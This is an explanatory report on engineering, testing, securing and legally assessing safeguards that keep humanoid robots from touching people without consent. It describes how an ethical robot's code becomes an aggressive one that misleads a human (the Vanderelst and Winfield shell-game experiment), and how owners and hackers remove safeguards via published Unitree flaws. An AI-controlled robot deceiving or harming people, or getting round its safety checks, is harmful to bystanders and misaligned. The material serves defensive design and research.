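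A speed filter cannot fully control a robot's fall. ScienceAlert describes a Unitree H1 that walked up to a crowd barrier at a lantern festival in China and seemed to lunge at an elderly woman, nearly headbutting her. People argued about whether it had attacked her or tripped. If it tripped, its motors no longer fully controlled where its body went, and only more distance from the crowd or a softer, lighter robot would have reduced the danger.

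### Hugs, lifting and washing

The task requires some contact, so the filter must be able to open part of the zone. Liu and colleagues do something similar when they remove the chosen switch from the list of obstacles and leave its neighbour protected. In simulation, they also restrict contact to part of an object and to certain directions. In the same way, once a resident has confirmed that a washing robot may wash her back, the filter could open that region and keep the others closed.

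A robot that lifts someone out of bed may have to put one arm under their thighs, a few centimetres from the buttocks. A margin of 0.23 metres around protected regions would make this impossible. The robot can use a smaller margin if it moves very slowly and has touch sensors in its arms. If the grip requires touching a protected region, the request for confirmation should name that region.

When a small robot, for example one 120 centimetres tall, hugs a standing adult, its arms go around the person's hips or waist. A properly working filter would block most such hugs, so a manufacturer might do better to leave the function out or restrict it to seated people who have confirmed that they want a hug.

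The barrier also gives a simple way to handle withdrawal of consent. Suppose the robot's hand is on a resident's thigh when she says "stop". The filter closes the region again, with the 0.10-metre margin from the first example. Because the distance is zero, *h* is −0.10, and the condition at first requires the hand to move away at 0.2 metres per second or more. The hand is almost 9 centimetres clear after one second. If something blocks its way, the robot should release its grip and make the arm go limp, unless it is supporting her weight.

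A massage client lies still on a table, which makes a map of the body more reliable. The robot could scan the body first, mark the regions it may work on and reject any stroke that would leave them. If the client turned over, the map would be wrong, and the robot would have to lift its arms and scan again. A bathing robot needs the same hard boundaries, even if it also uses a comfort ranking like the one in *PrioriTouch*, because a ranking doesn't forbid contact anywhere.

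The zone does not prevent gestures made from half a metre away, which is outside every margin in the table. The separate rule that blocks a list of stored motions near people could use the same distance measurement, with a limit of perhaps two metres.

### Leaving parts out

A manufacturer can also leave out parts or functions that make a robot suitable for sexual use. The Chinese company HokMind, founded in 2026, makes humanoids with very realistic faces. According to 72news.ru, it decided not to put flexible sensors in the robots' skin, so that people would not use the robots specifically to satisfy men's needs.

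Leaving out touch sensors may make the robot less attractive to a buyer who wants it for sex, but it does little to protect the people the robot touches, because the robot can still press its hand or hips against a stranger. Their absence could also make the robot less safe, since a robot with touch-sensitive skin can detect contact that its cameras missed and pull back. A company worried about sexual use would do better to keep the sensors and use them to stop the robot.

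Omitting realistic hands has a similar weakness, since a robot without them can still touch people. Limiting the joints is more useful, because a robot whose waist cannot move quickly back and forth will be poor at thrusting, whoever sends the command. However, walking, bending and recovering from a stumble use many of the same joints, so restricting them too far makes the robot fall more often.

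## Testing and proving that the rule holds

A manufacturer can build in a consent check, a guardrail and a keep-out zone and still sell a robot that gropes people, because any of these may contain a mistake. The claim that the safeguards work can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- The rule is consistent. No situation arises in which the robot cannot obey every part of it.
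- The software obeys the rule, given the data it has. It never starts contact when its own records show no valid consent.
- The robot obeys the rule in the world. Its hand does not touch someone who has not agreed.

SLEEC rule checkers test whether the rules are consistent by searching for conflicts between them. For small programs, a mathematical proof can show that the software obeys the rule given the data it receives. Only physical trials show what the robot's hand actually does, but no number of trials can prove that it will always obey the rule.

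### A robot with a proven decision module

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a precisely worded requirement. One common method is model checking, in which a program checks every state that a model of the software can reach, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs. If the program finds a violation, it returns the steps that led to it, so engineers can see what to fix.

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* describes what Bremner, Dennis and colleagues believe was the first formally verified ethical robot. Their 2019 experiment used two small humanoids in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One played a human and, in the main trials, walked towards an object that the researchers had labelled dangerous. The other could head for an object or step into the "human's" path. Before it moved, its software simulated each option and scored how close the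 human would come to danger, how close the robot would come to danger, and how far the robot would end up from its goal. A decision module then compared the scores and chose an option according to Asimov's three laws, which the researchers used only because they are simple and familiar.

For a choice between two options, the model checker proved three statements about this module:

1. It picks an option that puts the human in significant danger only if the alternative is worse for the human.
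2. It picks an option that leaves the robot further from a goal the human has ordered only if the alternative would put the human in more danger.
3. It picks an option that is more dangerous for the robot only if the alternative would be worse for the human or for the ordered goal.

The model had 1,192 states, and each proof took less than a minute. With three options, the number of combinations grew so fast that the researchers stopped the run after a week. They succeeded only after adding assumptions, for example that if option A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue informally that this assumption holds as long as distances behave normally. Even with these assumptions, the model had about 1.7 million states and each proof took between 64 and 76 hours.

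Without these assumptions, the checker quickly found a case in which the robot chose nothing because the comparisons formed a cycle. A robot with its hand on someone could break the consent rule by choosing nothing, so its software needs to make it let go by default.

The proof covers none of the steps that produced the scores. Four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and the objects. The researchers had decided in advance which object was dangerous. The simulation assumed that the human walks in a straight line towards an object and doesn't know whether it is dangerous. The model checker fed the decision module possible results of comparing the scores, but it could not test whether a score matched what was happening in the arena. It also checked an automatic translation of the module, not the program running in the robot. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show a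 robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but write that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons".

In an earlier attempt, a correct calculation gave results far from those in the laboratory. In physical experiments by Winfield and others, a small robot tried to keep two other robots, standing in for humans, from falling into a hole. It saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, modelled the scene as a five-by-five grid so that a model checker could check every possible case. On the grid, one human never fell in and the other did 72 per cent of the time. Dennis and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to the crude grid, where the robot could reach any square in one step.

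The consent check suits this kind of proof. Six yes-or-no facts decide whether a consent record is valid, such as whether it names the region and whether the person has withdrawn consent. These facts have 64 combinations, and the robot may start contact in only one. A model checker could check all 64, along with every order in which a record can expire or a person can withdraw consent.

The proof would still hold if the robot mistook a care-home resident, who wears no reflective markers, for her roommate. If the roommate had agreed to a wash, the software would find a valid record of consent and the robot would wash the wrong woman.

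One partial remedy is to check the proof's assumptions while the robot is running. Bremner and colleagues describe a monitor that reacts when those assumptions no longer hold. In a care robot, it could compare the results of two independent methods of identifying the resident and make the robot retreat if they disagreed.

A rule against harm in general would depend even more on perception. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) explain in *Designing robots that do no harm* that a robot would need software that links what the camera detects to each person's vulnerabilities. It would also have to recognise when to hand a decision to a human. Under a consent rule, the robot can look up a record instead of doing much of this.

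### Why large learned controllers resist proof

The decision module in that experiment consists of a few written rules. Many newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. To verify a network, a tool has to show that no input within a defined range produces a forbidden output. This can become dramatically harder as the network grows, and according to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026), existing tools can verify only networks far smaller than these models.

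*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) listed the verification of machine learning among the unsolved problems, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues still called it open in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). A typical task in this yearly contest is to prove that an image classifier keeps its answer when the pixels of one picture change by no more than a small amount. For a robot, such a proof could show that the software still recognises a hip when there is a little noise in the image, but it could not show that the software still does so after the person turns round.

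Even with faster tools, someone would still have to define the range of inputs. An engineer can write a formula in pixels for "all images within this distance of that photograph", but nobody can write one for "all images of a person who has not agreed".

Corsi and colleagues avoid both obstacles by splitting the controller. A large model interprets the images and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives simple safety readings, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the movement. The verifier analyses only the small network and looks for safety readings at which that network acts safely regardless of the numbers from the large model. A hallucination in the large model therefore cannot invalidate the result. Where the verifier cannot certify the network, a separate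 shield checks each action as the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones.

In three simulated settings, the combined system committed no safety violations, and one of the trained controllers also worked on a physical robot without retraining. The guarantee is strong but not absolute, because the verification method can certify regions that contain a small share of unsafe inputs.

This design would suit a street robot that must not touch anyone, since a laser scanner measures the distance to a person as well as to a wall. A washing robot would also need inputs for whether a valid consent record exists and how far away each protected region is. The record is easy to supply, but the distance comes from body-pose software. That software is usually a learned network itself, so the proof would again depend on unverified perception.

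The same limit applies to formal methods for robots in general. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and finds that formal guarantees hold only if the criteria, the estimates of the robot's surroundings and the assumed physics are accurate. It also finds that checks generally become less credible as they use fewer resources and run earlier and more often. For example, *Pre-VLA* (2026) proposes a lightweight learned model that assesses a robot's planned actions before the robot carries them out. This could catch mistakes in time, but the model also makes errors, which someone has to measure.

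### What clean trials show

Where proof stops, manufacturers have to count failures. Suppose the robot breaks the rule in a share *p* of encounters, and each encounter is independent of the others. The probability of *n* encounters without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit for *p*, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

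After 300 clean trials, a tester can put the failure rate below about 1 per cent. That is not reassuring if the robot sells well, because 100,000 robots that each come close to people 20 times a day would have 2 million encounters daily.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Violations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2 |
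| 1 in 730 million | about 2.2 billion | 1 a year |

At one minute each, 3 million trials would take 100 robots three weeks of continuous running. A large manufacturer could do that with mannequins, but it would be impractical with human volunteers. A single violation would raise the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million. If engineers then fixed the fault in the software, the count would, strictly speaking, have to restart at zero, as it would after every later update that could affect contact.

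The trials must also resemble real encounters and differ from one another. A thousand runs with the same mannequin in the same lighting provide little more evidence than a few. The average failure rate can also be low while one group of people faces a much higher risk. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a person lying on the ground, and the robot wrongly touches 1 per cent of those people, this fault adds only one wrongful touch per million encounters to the overall rate. Corsi and colleagues add that failures may appear in conditions nobody tested.

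Robots already in use could supply far more data, but an event log that records no violation doesn't prove that none occurred. A robot that mistakes a hip for a door handle will log an ordinary movement. The manufacturer would have to compare the logs with complaints, but many people who are touched without their consent never complain.

### Chance failures and deliberate ones

The 3/n bound applies to encounters that resemble a random sample. It doesn't apply when someone is trying to make the robot break the rule, because they will repeat and vary what nearly worked, and can share the result with other owners.

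Suppose the robot fails only when four unusual conditions coincide, which happens by chance in one encounter in a million. Someone who knows the conditions can arrange them every time, so the failure rate for that person's target is close to 100 per cent. If one owner in 1,000 in the imaginary fleet did this once a day, there would be 100 deliberate violations a day in addition to the two accidental ones, even if the robot had passed three million trials without a failure.

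Testers therefore need a separate exercise in which skilled people try to make the robot break the rule. Wan and colleagues describe a similar search, for inputs that an automatic checker gets wrong, as one of three ways researchers assess such checkers. Testers can report how many people searched, for how long, what access they had and what they found. These results don't give a failure rate or justify a claim that a robot is "99.9 per cent resistant to misuse", because testers don't know what the next person will try.

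### A test programme

Testing should start in simulation, where a mistake hurts nobody. Engineers can run the robot's real software with millions of virtual people of different heights, in coats, wheelchairs and crowds. They can add delays, block a camera, shift the estimated position of a hip by 5 centimetres or swap two people's identities. Simulation is good for finding failures but gives weak evidence of how often they happen, as the grid experiment showed. Wan and colleagues warn that artificially generated trials can show a success where the real robot would have failed. Testers should therefore repeat a sample of the simulated runs on the physical robot, including some that it passed.

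The next stage uses mannequins with touch sensors over the protected regions, movable joints and a loudspeaker. The sensors record where and when the robot makes contact, independently of its event log. Child-sized mannequins allow tests that nobody should run with children. However, pose software trained on people may perform differently on mannequins, so its results also need checking against human bodies.

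Tests with consenting adults come last, after the robot has passed with mannequins. Engineers can label the volunteer's forearm or shoulder as a protected region in the software, so that a failure results in an unwanted touch there. Volunteers can stop the test at any time, and an observer holds a separate stop control. Engineers can also ask volunteers to fall silent and keep still, to test whether the robot lets go when they don't answer its question.

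Eight scripted cases would cover much of the rule:

| Situation | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | An operator steers the robot towards one person in a group | It touches nobody |
| Bystander | Someone triggers a listed stored motion with a person one metre away | The motion does not start |
| Bystander | A person backs into the standing robot | It moves clear within one second |
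| Bystander | The user says "yes" on another person's behalf | It does not touch that person |
| Withdrawal | A person says "stop" or pushes the arm away | It leaves the region within one second |
| Withdrawal | A person falls silent and stops moving | It asks again, gets no answer and lets go |
| Care | A resident agrees to have her back washed but not her thigh | It washes the back and leaves the thigh alone |
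| Care | A care worker takes over remotely without stating a purpose | It blocks contact with protected regions |

Nurses and care-home residents should help set the pass conditions. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a proposed "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. When a robot washes someone, people who give or receive care are probably better judges of its choices than ethicists are.

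The testers should also count wrongful refusals, because a robot that never moves would pass the four cases that only require it to hold back. They should measure how narrowly the robot passed each run. A robot that must let go within one second passes at both 0.3 and 0.98 seconds, but the slower run nearly failed. Wan and colleagues describe a score for this, the satisfaction margin, which is positive when a run meets the requirement and grows with the room to spare. Testers can use low scores to choose the conditions for the next runs.

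With 300 runs per case and five minutes per run, the mannequin tests would take 200 hours, which is feasible. But they would not show directly whether the rule holds for people with dementia and anyone else who cannot consent to an experiment. The robot would first be tested with them during actual care, so a human carer should be present.

### What a certificate could honestly claim

After a successful programme, an independent inspector could sign a statement like this one:

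> Model A, with software version 4.2 and its original sensors, made no forbidden contact in 300 mannequin runs of each of the eight listed cases. With 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate in each case is below 1 per cent under the conditions tested. A proof covering every combination of modelled inputs shows that the consent module never starts contact with a protected region without a valid record or a rescue exception. The proof assumes that the robot has correctly identified the person, the region and the purpose.

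The inspector should attach the test conditions and the report from the people who tried to make the robot fail. The claim that "this robot cannot commit a sexual assault" would be false. Calling the robot "99 per cent safe" would be misleading, because a failure rate just under 1 per cent could mean almost 20,000 violations a day in the imaginary fleet, although the true rate might be far lower.

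The statement would also apply only to the version tested. The inspector would have to repeat the proof after an update that changes the consent module, and the physical tests after one that changes anything affecting perception or movement. If an owner replaced the software, the certificate would no longer apply to the robot.

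## Owners and intruders who remove the safeguard

Some owners will have a reason to replace their robot's software with a version without safeguards. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argue in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that even the software that makes a robot behave ethically can make it behave unethically, so building an ethical robot makes an unethical one easier to build.

### How an ethical robot becomes an aggressive one

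To help someone, a robot has to predict what they will do, know what is good or bad for them, and work out how its actions would change the outcome. The robot needs the same abilities if someone wants it to cheat or hurt that person.

Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this with a version of the shell game, in which a player must find the ball under one of several cups. Two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, played a human and her assistant. Two spots on the floor stood for the cups, and only the assistant had the information about which was correct. When the "human" set off towards a spot, the assistant's software predicted where she was going. About once a second, it compared five actions the assistant could take: doing nothing, walking to either spot, or pointing to either spot.

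The researchers ran three versions of the experiment:

- **Ethical.** Only the human's result counted. If she headed for the wrong spot, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right one. Otherwise it left her alone.
- **Competitive.** Only the assistant's own result counted. It walked to the correct spot itself, whatever she did.
- **Aggressive.** The human's loss counted as a success. The assistant pointed her to the wrong spot when she was heading for the right one, and did nothing when she was already making a mistake.

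Vanderelst and Winfield's versions of the robot differed in a single line of code, which set whose result counted and whether a loss was good or bad. They conclude that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that legislation is needed. Without legislation, they expect that developing ethical robots will increase the risk of malpractice.

The experiments show that the same machinery can serve both purposes, but they provide little evidence of how easy misuse would be outside the laboratory. The robot playing the human was programmed to follow the assistant's pointing, whereas a real player might become suspicious. The researchers could also change one line easily because they had full access to code they knew well. The buyer of a sealed robot may be unable to open the file or tell which line to change.

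### Whether the argument defeats a keep-out limit

A keep-out limit depends only on distance and doesn't weigh anyone's interests, so it is easy to remove but gives an attacker little to exploit. If someone deletes it, the robot becomes exactly as dangerous as one that never had it.

The argument is stronger for a care robot, which needs a map of the resident's body. Software that locates a hip so the robot can avoid it could also help the robot reach it. The added danger is modest, because software for finding joints in camera images is already widely available. A street robot that treats the whole person as a protected region needs less information, and it has to detect people anyway to avoid walking into them. A waist joint that cannot move quickly contains no information that anyone could repurpose.

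Levy's proposed robot, which would learn to read a partner's wishes, is much more exposed to misuse. Software that can tell when a woman is hesitating could also help someone choose the moment when she is most likely to give in. This is another reason to base the consent rule on a recorded answer and to use inferences about her wishes only to stop the robot.

Whether engineering can prevent misuse also depends on who is attempting it. A technical safeguard cannot stop a manufacturer that wants an unethical robot, because the manufacturer writes the software and controls the locks. A teenager who buys a finished robot has much less access, so engineering may be enough to stop him, or at least to make the attempt more trouble than it is worth.

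### Who would misuse a robot

The Cologne allegation concerns an owner and a stranger, but research on other technology suggests that abuse in the home deserves at least as much attention. Technology-facilitated abuse is the deliberate misuse of digital systems to coerce, harass or abuse someone. *What is tech abuse and how can we tackle it?*, from VISION, a British research consortium on violence, associates it mainly with domestic abuse and stalking, but also with workplaces, institutions and strangers. According to *Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse* (Bellini, 2024), it is common in most reported cases of violence between partners, and abusers often use whatever technology is readily available. Making ordinary robots difficult to misuse could therefore prevent some abuse, even if an expert could still defeat the safeguards.

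In *Anticipating the Use of Robots in Domestic Abuse*, Winkle and Mulvihill (2024) developed a typology of how abusers could use robots. As Azeem and colleagues summarise it, an abuser could use a robot as an avatar or a tool, to act or spy on his behalf, or could damage a robot that his victim cherishes. The abuse may be physical, psychological or sexual. The contact rule applies to a man who uses a robot as an avatar by steering its hand towards his partner from another city, but it doesn't protect a woman whose partner smashes a robot she is attached to.

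University of Bristol's *Exploring Robots and Gendered Harm* describes the typology as "horizon-scanning", an account of what might happen, and adds that it could also be relevant to social care and criminal justice. The evidence from existing devices is firmer. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding, 2020) reviewed research on abuse through smart-home devices and found that they make domestic abuse more effective and less risky for the abuser. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, explains that victims often find such abuse especially hard to escape because technology lets abusers reach them from a distance. With a robot, a man who has moved out, or whom a court has barred from the house, could also touch his victim if his account still worked.

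Outsiders are a separate danger. Azeem and colleagues cite FBI reports of criminals who take over laptops and use their data and sensors for extortion or abuse. *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2025) covers damage to household objects caused by hacked devices with moving parts. A humanoid has far more moving parts than most household devices and can move between rooms.

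A robot that detects and reports abuse could put the victim in more danger if it wrongly reports a couple or if its report reaches the abuser first. According to *Designing Robots to Help Women* (2024), Winkle and Mulvihill advise caution about detecting domestic violence with household sensors or phone apps, citing research that found digital interventions can be overhyped and have hidden costs and unintended consequences. Blocking the contact doesn't require the robot to judge the relationship.

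### Known weaknesses and their repair

Some consumer humanoids have had serious security problems. On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of the Unitree G1. Either one could give an attacker full control of a computer inside the robot, and one of them worked from within Bluetooth range. Fakti's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* reports that this computer manages the motors, cameras and sensors, so an attacker could cause dangerous movements as well as steal data.

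It is less clear how far Unitree has repaired the flaws. Fakti says the company paid Laflamme a $5,000 reward and released initial updates. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reports that Unitree had apparently closed a related gap in its online service, but that nobody had publicly verified a corrected version of the robot's own software by the day of the disclosure. Both accounts may be right, because the initial updates may not have fixed everything. Installing the latest update is sensible for owners, but it doesn't prove that the robot is secure.

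SC Media adds that nobody had confirmed whether the flaws affect other Unitree models. The press has identified the robot in Cologne as a different model, so the flaws are not evidence that an outsider controlled it. Libero's *Robot umanoidi cinesi nelle aziende* describes another Bluetooth flaw, UniPwn, which affected several Unitree models and could let an attack spread from one robot to the next.

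The problem affects more than one company. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a December roundup, also covers flaws in robot vacuums and a four-legged robot, only some of which have been repaired. It mentions a new database of robot weaknesses, most of which can be exploited without touching the machine. The roundup still describes the practical risk to most British households as small, which is plausible while few of them own a robot that could grab a person.

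In 2020, the security firm Pen Test Partners disclosed a flaw in the Cellmate, an internet-connected chastity device, that could have let outsiders lock it on its wearers. Some users later reported ransom demands. A wearer who had agreed to let a partner control the lock had not agreed to let a stranger do so.

### Making the safeguard hard to remove

Signed software is a basic defence against tampering. Before releasing a program, the manufacturer calculates a short digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The robot holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. If someone changes a single line, the fingerprint changes and the robot rejects the program. This stops owners and intruders from installing a version without the consent check, provided they cannot get around the signature check. However, a signature only shows who released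 a program, so an old version with a known flaw would still pass. The robot should therefore also reject versions whose flaws the manufacturer has since fixed.

Signatures are less useful for stored motions. If a robot accepted only signed motions, its owner could not teach it a dance, and a signed motion could still end in contact with a bystander. A better design lets owners make their own motions and has the robot check each movement as it happens.

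A check at installation can't detect later changes to the stored software. Secure start-up is meant to detect them by checking the software each time the robot starts. A small program built permanently into a chip checks the next program, which checks the one after it, until the whole system is running. If any check fails, the motors stay off. An intruder who takes over a program once it is running can still act, at least until the next restart.

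A separate safety processor limits what such an intruder can do. This small second computer sits between the main computer and the motors and enforces the keep-out limit. Buyers cannot change it through the developer kit, the set of tools they use to write their own programs. If an intruder takes over the main computer and orders the robot's hand towards a bystander's hip, the safety processor slows or blocks the hand. It would do the same if the order came from an operator's joystick, a stored motion or a bad plan, so it covers more routes than any other defence here. Sermanet and colleagues' unbuilt "safety brain" would sit in a similar place.

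The processor needs at least one distance sensor connected directly to it, so that it can detect people without relying on the main computer. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the main computer can report an empty street, and the processor will allow the hand to touch someone. A small processor may not be able to run detailed body-pose software, but a street robot doesn't need it, because it only has to keep away from the whole person. A robot that washes people would need a more powerful and expensive processor, or would have to refuse intimate tasks whenever the processor and the main computer disagree.

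With authenticated remote control, the robot obeys only a remote or app verified as belonging to an authorised account. This keeps out strangers who have no access to such an account or device, and it can link each command in the event log to an account. It does not stop an owner who harasses people, someone with a stolen password, or an abusive partner who set up the account. In Plutopia News Network's interview *Leonie Tanczer*, Tanczer, who researches technology and abuse, warns that one account holder may have disproportionate control over a shared device. Stronger authentication can increase that control, because it also prevents other people in the house from operating the robot.

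Anyone within reach of the robot should be able to stop it without an account, by pressing a button on its body or saying "stop". Strangers would sometimes stop a robot for fun, but a bystander's ability to end unwanted contact matters more. The robot should keep its balance as it stops, and the account holder should not be able to disable the stop function.

Tanczer also calls for transparent access records, which would let a woman see that her former partner had connected to the robot the night before. But the same record might show him when she had stopped the robot or removed his access. Alshehri and colleagues found that many recommendations against abuse through smart-home devices conflict with one another because they overlook the different phases of abuse. Designers could reduce this conflict by letting each resident see who has controlled the robot near them, without letting the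 account holder see who has read the record.

Remote disabling requires a network connection. Vanderelst and Winfield describe a robot that must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and stops working if the check fails. This could disable a robot whose owner has altered the rules, and a manufacturer could use a similar connection to shut down a stolen robot or one involved in an assault. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that the check would deter determined designers or hackers. Remote disabling also comes too late to prevent a first assault by a robot with unaltered software.

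The designer must also decide what the robot does when it loses its connection. If it keeps working normally, anyone can avoid the check by disconnecting it. If it stops at once, an internet failure could leave a care-home resident halfway out of bed. A reasonable compromise is a temporary permit that lets the robot work offline for a week, for example. When the permit expires, the robot would finish any task that supports a person's weight and refuse further tasks that involve touch. The server needs strong protection, because someone who took it over could disable thousands of robots.

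None of these defences works once someone has replaced the robot's controller with their own. Manufacturers can make this harder by building motors that respond only to the original safety processor. The owner would then have to replace the motors' electronics as well, which amounts to rebuilding much of the robot. People who build a robot from parts have no safeguard to remove. Vanderelst and Winfield are right that engineering cannot solve this case, and the law has to deal with the builder. Still, building a humanoid that can walk up to somebody takes far more skill and patience than buying one, so locks on mass-produced robots could prevent much of the casual misuse.

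### The dispute over locked robots

The case for locking a robot is that removing its keep-out limit endangers people who have no say in the decision, whereas an owner who removes the limit on an ordinary power tool is often the person most likely to get hurt. Locks also make it easier to trace what happened, because investigators can trust an event log more if the owner could not rewrite it.

Researchers have good reasons to object to locking robots completely. Liu and colleagues could test their safety filter on a Unitree G1 because the robot accepted commands from outside software, and Laflamme's work on the G1 EDU found flaws that its manufacturer could repair. A complete lock could hide such flaws from everyone except the manufacturer and the most determined attackers. It would also protect a bad rule as effectively as a good one, which is a concern given Vanderelst and Winfield's warning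 about unscrupulous manufacturers.

A practical objection to locking robots is that it can prevent repairs. If a robot rejects every part that its manufacturer has not approved, a worn-out motor can make an expensive machine unusable. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt or stops issuing updates, owners of locked robots cannot fix security flaws themselves. Manufacturers could let repairers register a new motor after the safety processor has tested it, and an independent body could hold the signing keys in case the company closes.

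Privacy is harder to reconcile with remote checks, because a robot that reports to a server also has cameras, microphones and perhaps a record of which body parts each person agreed to have washed. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) examines what the EU's "Chat Control" proposal could mean for human-robot interaction. In its original form, the proposal would have allowed authorities to order online services to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. A similar duty for robots could turn a protection against abuse into surveillance of the home. A server can check a robot's safety software without such surveillance if the robot sends only a fingerprint of that software and stores images and consent records locally.

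Owners also argue that they should control what they have bought. This is a strong argument for letting them change the robot's voice, walking style, dances and planner, but a weak one for letting them set how closely the robot may approach a stranger's body. A manufacturer could therefore leave most of the robot open and lock only the safety processor, while publishing that processor's code for anyone to inspect. Researchers who need to change the code could use a special version of the robot that moves only inside a fenced test area. The lock would protect very few people if the manufacturer sold that version to anyone who claimed to be a developer.

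## Who is legally responsible

When a robot touches someone without consent, legal responsibility has to fall on a person or company, because a court cannot punish a machine or make it pay damages. According to Digitalic, investigators in the Cologne case have to trace the commands, decisions and human behaviour that led to the alleged contact. German lawyers also disagree about which crime, if any, a person identified by that investigation would have committed.

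### Whether a robot's touch counts as touching

Police are treating the case as an insult under section 185 of the German criminal code. Their statement gives no reason for this choice, according to Heute's *Roboter wegen sexueller Belästigung "festgenommen"*. The more obvious offence is sexual harassment under section 184i. As quoted in Eisele's *Grapschen als Sexualdelikt*, that section covers anyone who physically touches another person in a sexual manner and thereby harasses them. The penalty is a fine or up to two years in prison.

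If the owner had used his own hand, the alleged touch would very probably be serious enough to count as sexual harassment. In BayObLG (2026), a man had deliberately brushed a woman's buttocks three times during a hike, briefly and over her clothes, although she had told him some time earlier to stop such behaviour. Bavaria's highest criminal court held that each touch was sexual harassment.

The words "physically touches" are difficult to apply to a robot. Legal experts told the broadcaster RTL that the use of a robot could make it hard to prosecute the owners for harassment, because the offence generally requires direct contact between people, CBS News reports. SBS News quotes two German lawyers who disagree. Nicole Mutschke says that a robot is not the same as a person, so the necessary contact is missing. Arndt Kempgens says it makes no difference whether someone uses his hand or a robot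 as a kind of extended arm.

Mutschke relies on BGH (2021), in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the sexual harassment conviction of a man who had pulled down the trousers and underpants of two boys during rough play. The court wrote that the offence in principle requires contact between the offender's body and the victim's. It also cited legal commentaries that exclude touching by machines or third parties, but stressed that its own case was different.

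This is weaker support than it seems. The case involved no machine, so the court didn't have to decide whether a machine's touch counts. The court also explained that the requirement is mainly meant to exclude attacks without bodily contact, such as a sexual remark or a sexual act in front of someone, and a robot pressing against a girl is not an attack of that kind. However, the court upheld the conviction because only clothing had separated the man's body from the boys', and someone who steers a robot from three metres away never comes that close.

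Frauke Rostalski, who teaches criminal law at the University of Cologne, told Süddeutsche Zeitung that she assumes touching with a tool is enough, whether the tool is a stick or a robot. She told Freund that it hardly makes a difference to the person affected. A robot's touch might even be more degrading. Martin Ebers, who chairs the Robotics & AI Law Society, likewise says that all technology is legally a tool. If a robot does exactly what its operator tells it to do, he sees no difficulty attributing the act to the operator. This attribution determines who acted, but not whether the act was physical touching.

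An older dispute about human go-betweens gives Rostalski some support. Most commentaries say that people can commit sexual harassment only with their own bodies. Mitsch (2019), in *Sexuelle Belästigung (§ 184i StGB) und Straftaten aus Gruppen (§ 184j StGB)*, objects that these commentaries give no reasons, although German law normally allows a person to commit a crime through somebody else. Suppose a man tricks someone into touching a woman in a way that the person doing it doesn't realise is sexual. That person has no criminal intent, and on the prevailing view the man who arranged it also goes unpunished, even though the woman feels just as harassed. Mitsch adds that sexual assault (section 177), the more serious offence, doesn't require the offender's own body and differs from harassment only in degree. But he assumes that a human body part does the touching, so his argument does not fully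 cover robots.

Rostalski's reading is probably better. In ordinary usage, a person can touch someone with a stick, and the offence exists to protect the person touched. However, a prosecutor can't rely on winning the argument, because Germany's constitution forbids courts to stretch a criminal statute beyond its wording, and a defence lawyer could quote the Federal Court's remarks about machines.

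An insult charge does not depend on bodily contact, but section 185 protects a person's honour. Humanistische Union's *Die geplante Einführung der Strafbarkeit nichtkörperlicher sexueller Belästigungen* explains that sexual remarks are punishable as insults only if they injure that honour. For example, the broadcaster Deutschlandfunk reports that the Federal Court found no crime when a man of 65 told an 11-year-old girl to come with him so that he could touch her intimately. Rostalski thinks the behaviour alleged in Cologne would count as an insult because it was degrading, especially in public. If she is right, an insult charge could also cover thrusting movements that stop just short of contact, which section 184i does not cover.

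The choice between these offences barely affects the maximum sentence, since a public insult also carries up to two years for an adult, and juvenile law applies to a 16-year-old either way. The choice matters more for the girl, because a conviction for insult would treat the act as an attack on her honour rather than on her sexual self-determination. The livestream could be a separate offence, whoever controlled the robot. CBS News reports that investigators may also examine the unauthorised publication of images.

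### Statutes that mention objects

The Sexual Offences Act 2003 avoids the German problem in England and Wales. Under section 3, a person commits sexual assault by intentionally touching someone in a sexual way without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. Under section 79(8), touching includes contact "with any part of the body", "with anything else" and "through anything". Someone who deliberately steers a robot's hand onto a stranger's buttocks therefore touches that stranger. Section 2 covers penetration, including with objects.

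American federal law defines two relevant terms in section 2246 of Title 18, which applies in places under federal jurisdiction, such as federal prisons. A "sexual act" includes penetration "by any object" with intent to abuse, humiliate, harass, degrade or arouse. "Sexual contact", the lesser category, means intentionally touching certain parts of the body, including the buttocks, with the same kind of intent. This second definition doesn't mention objects or specify what has to do the touching, so a defence lawyer could try the German argument there too.

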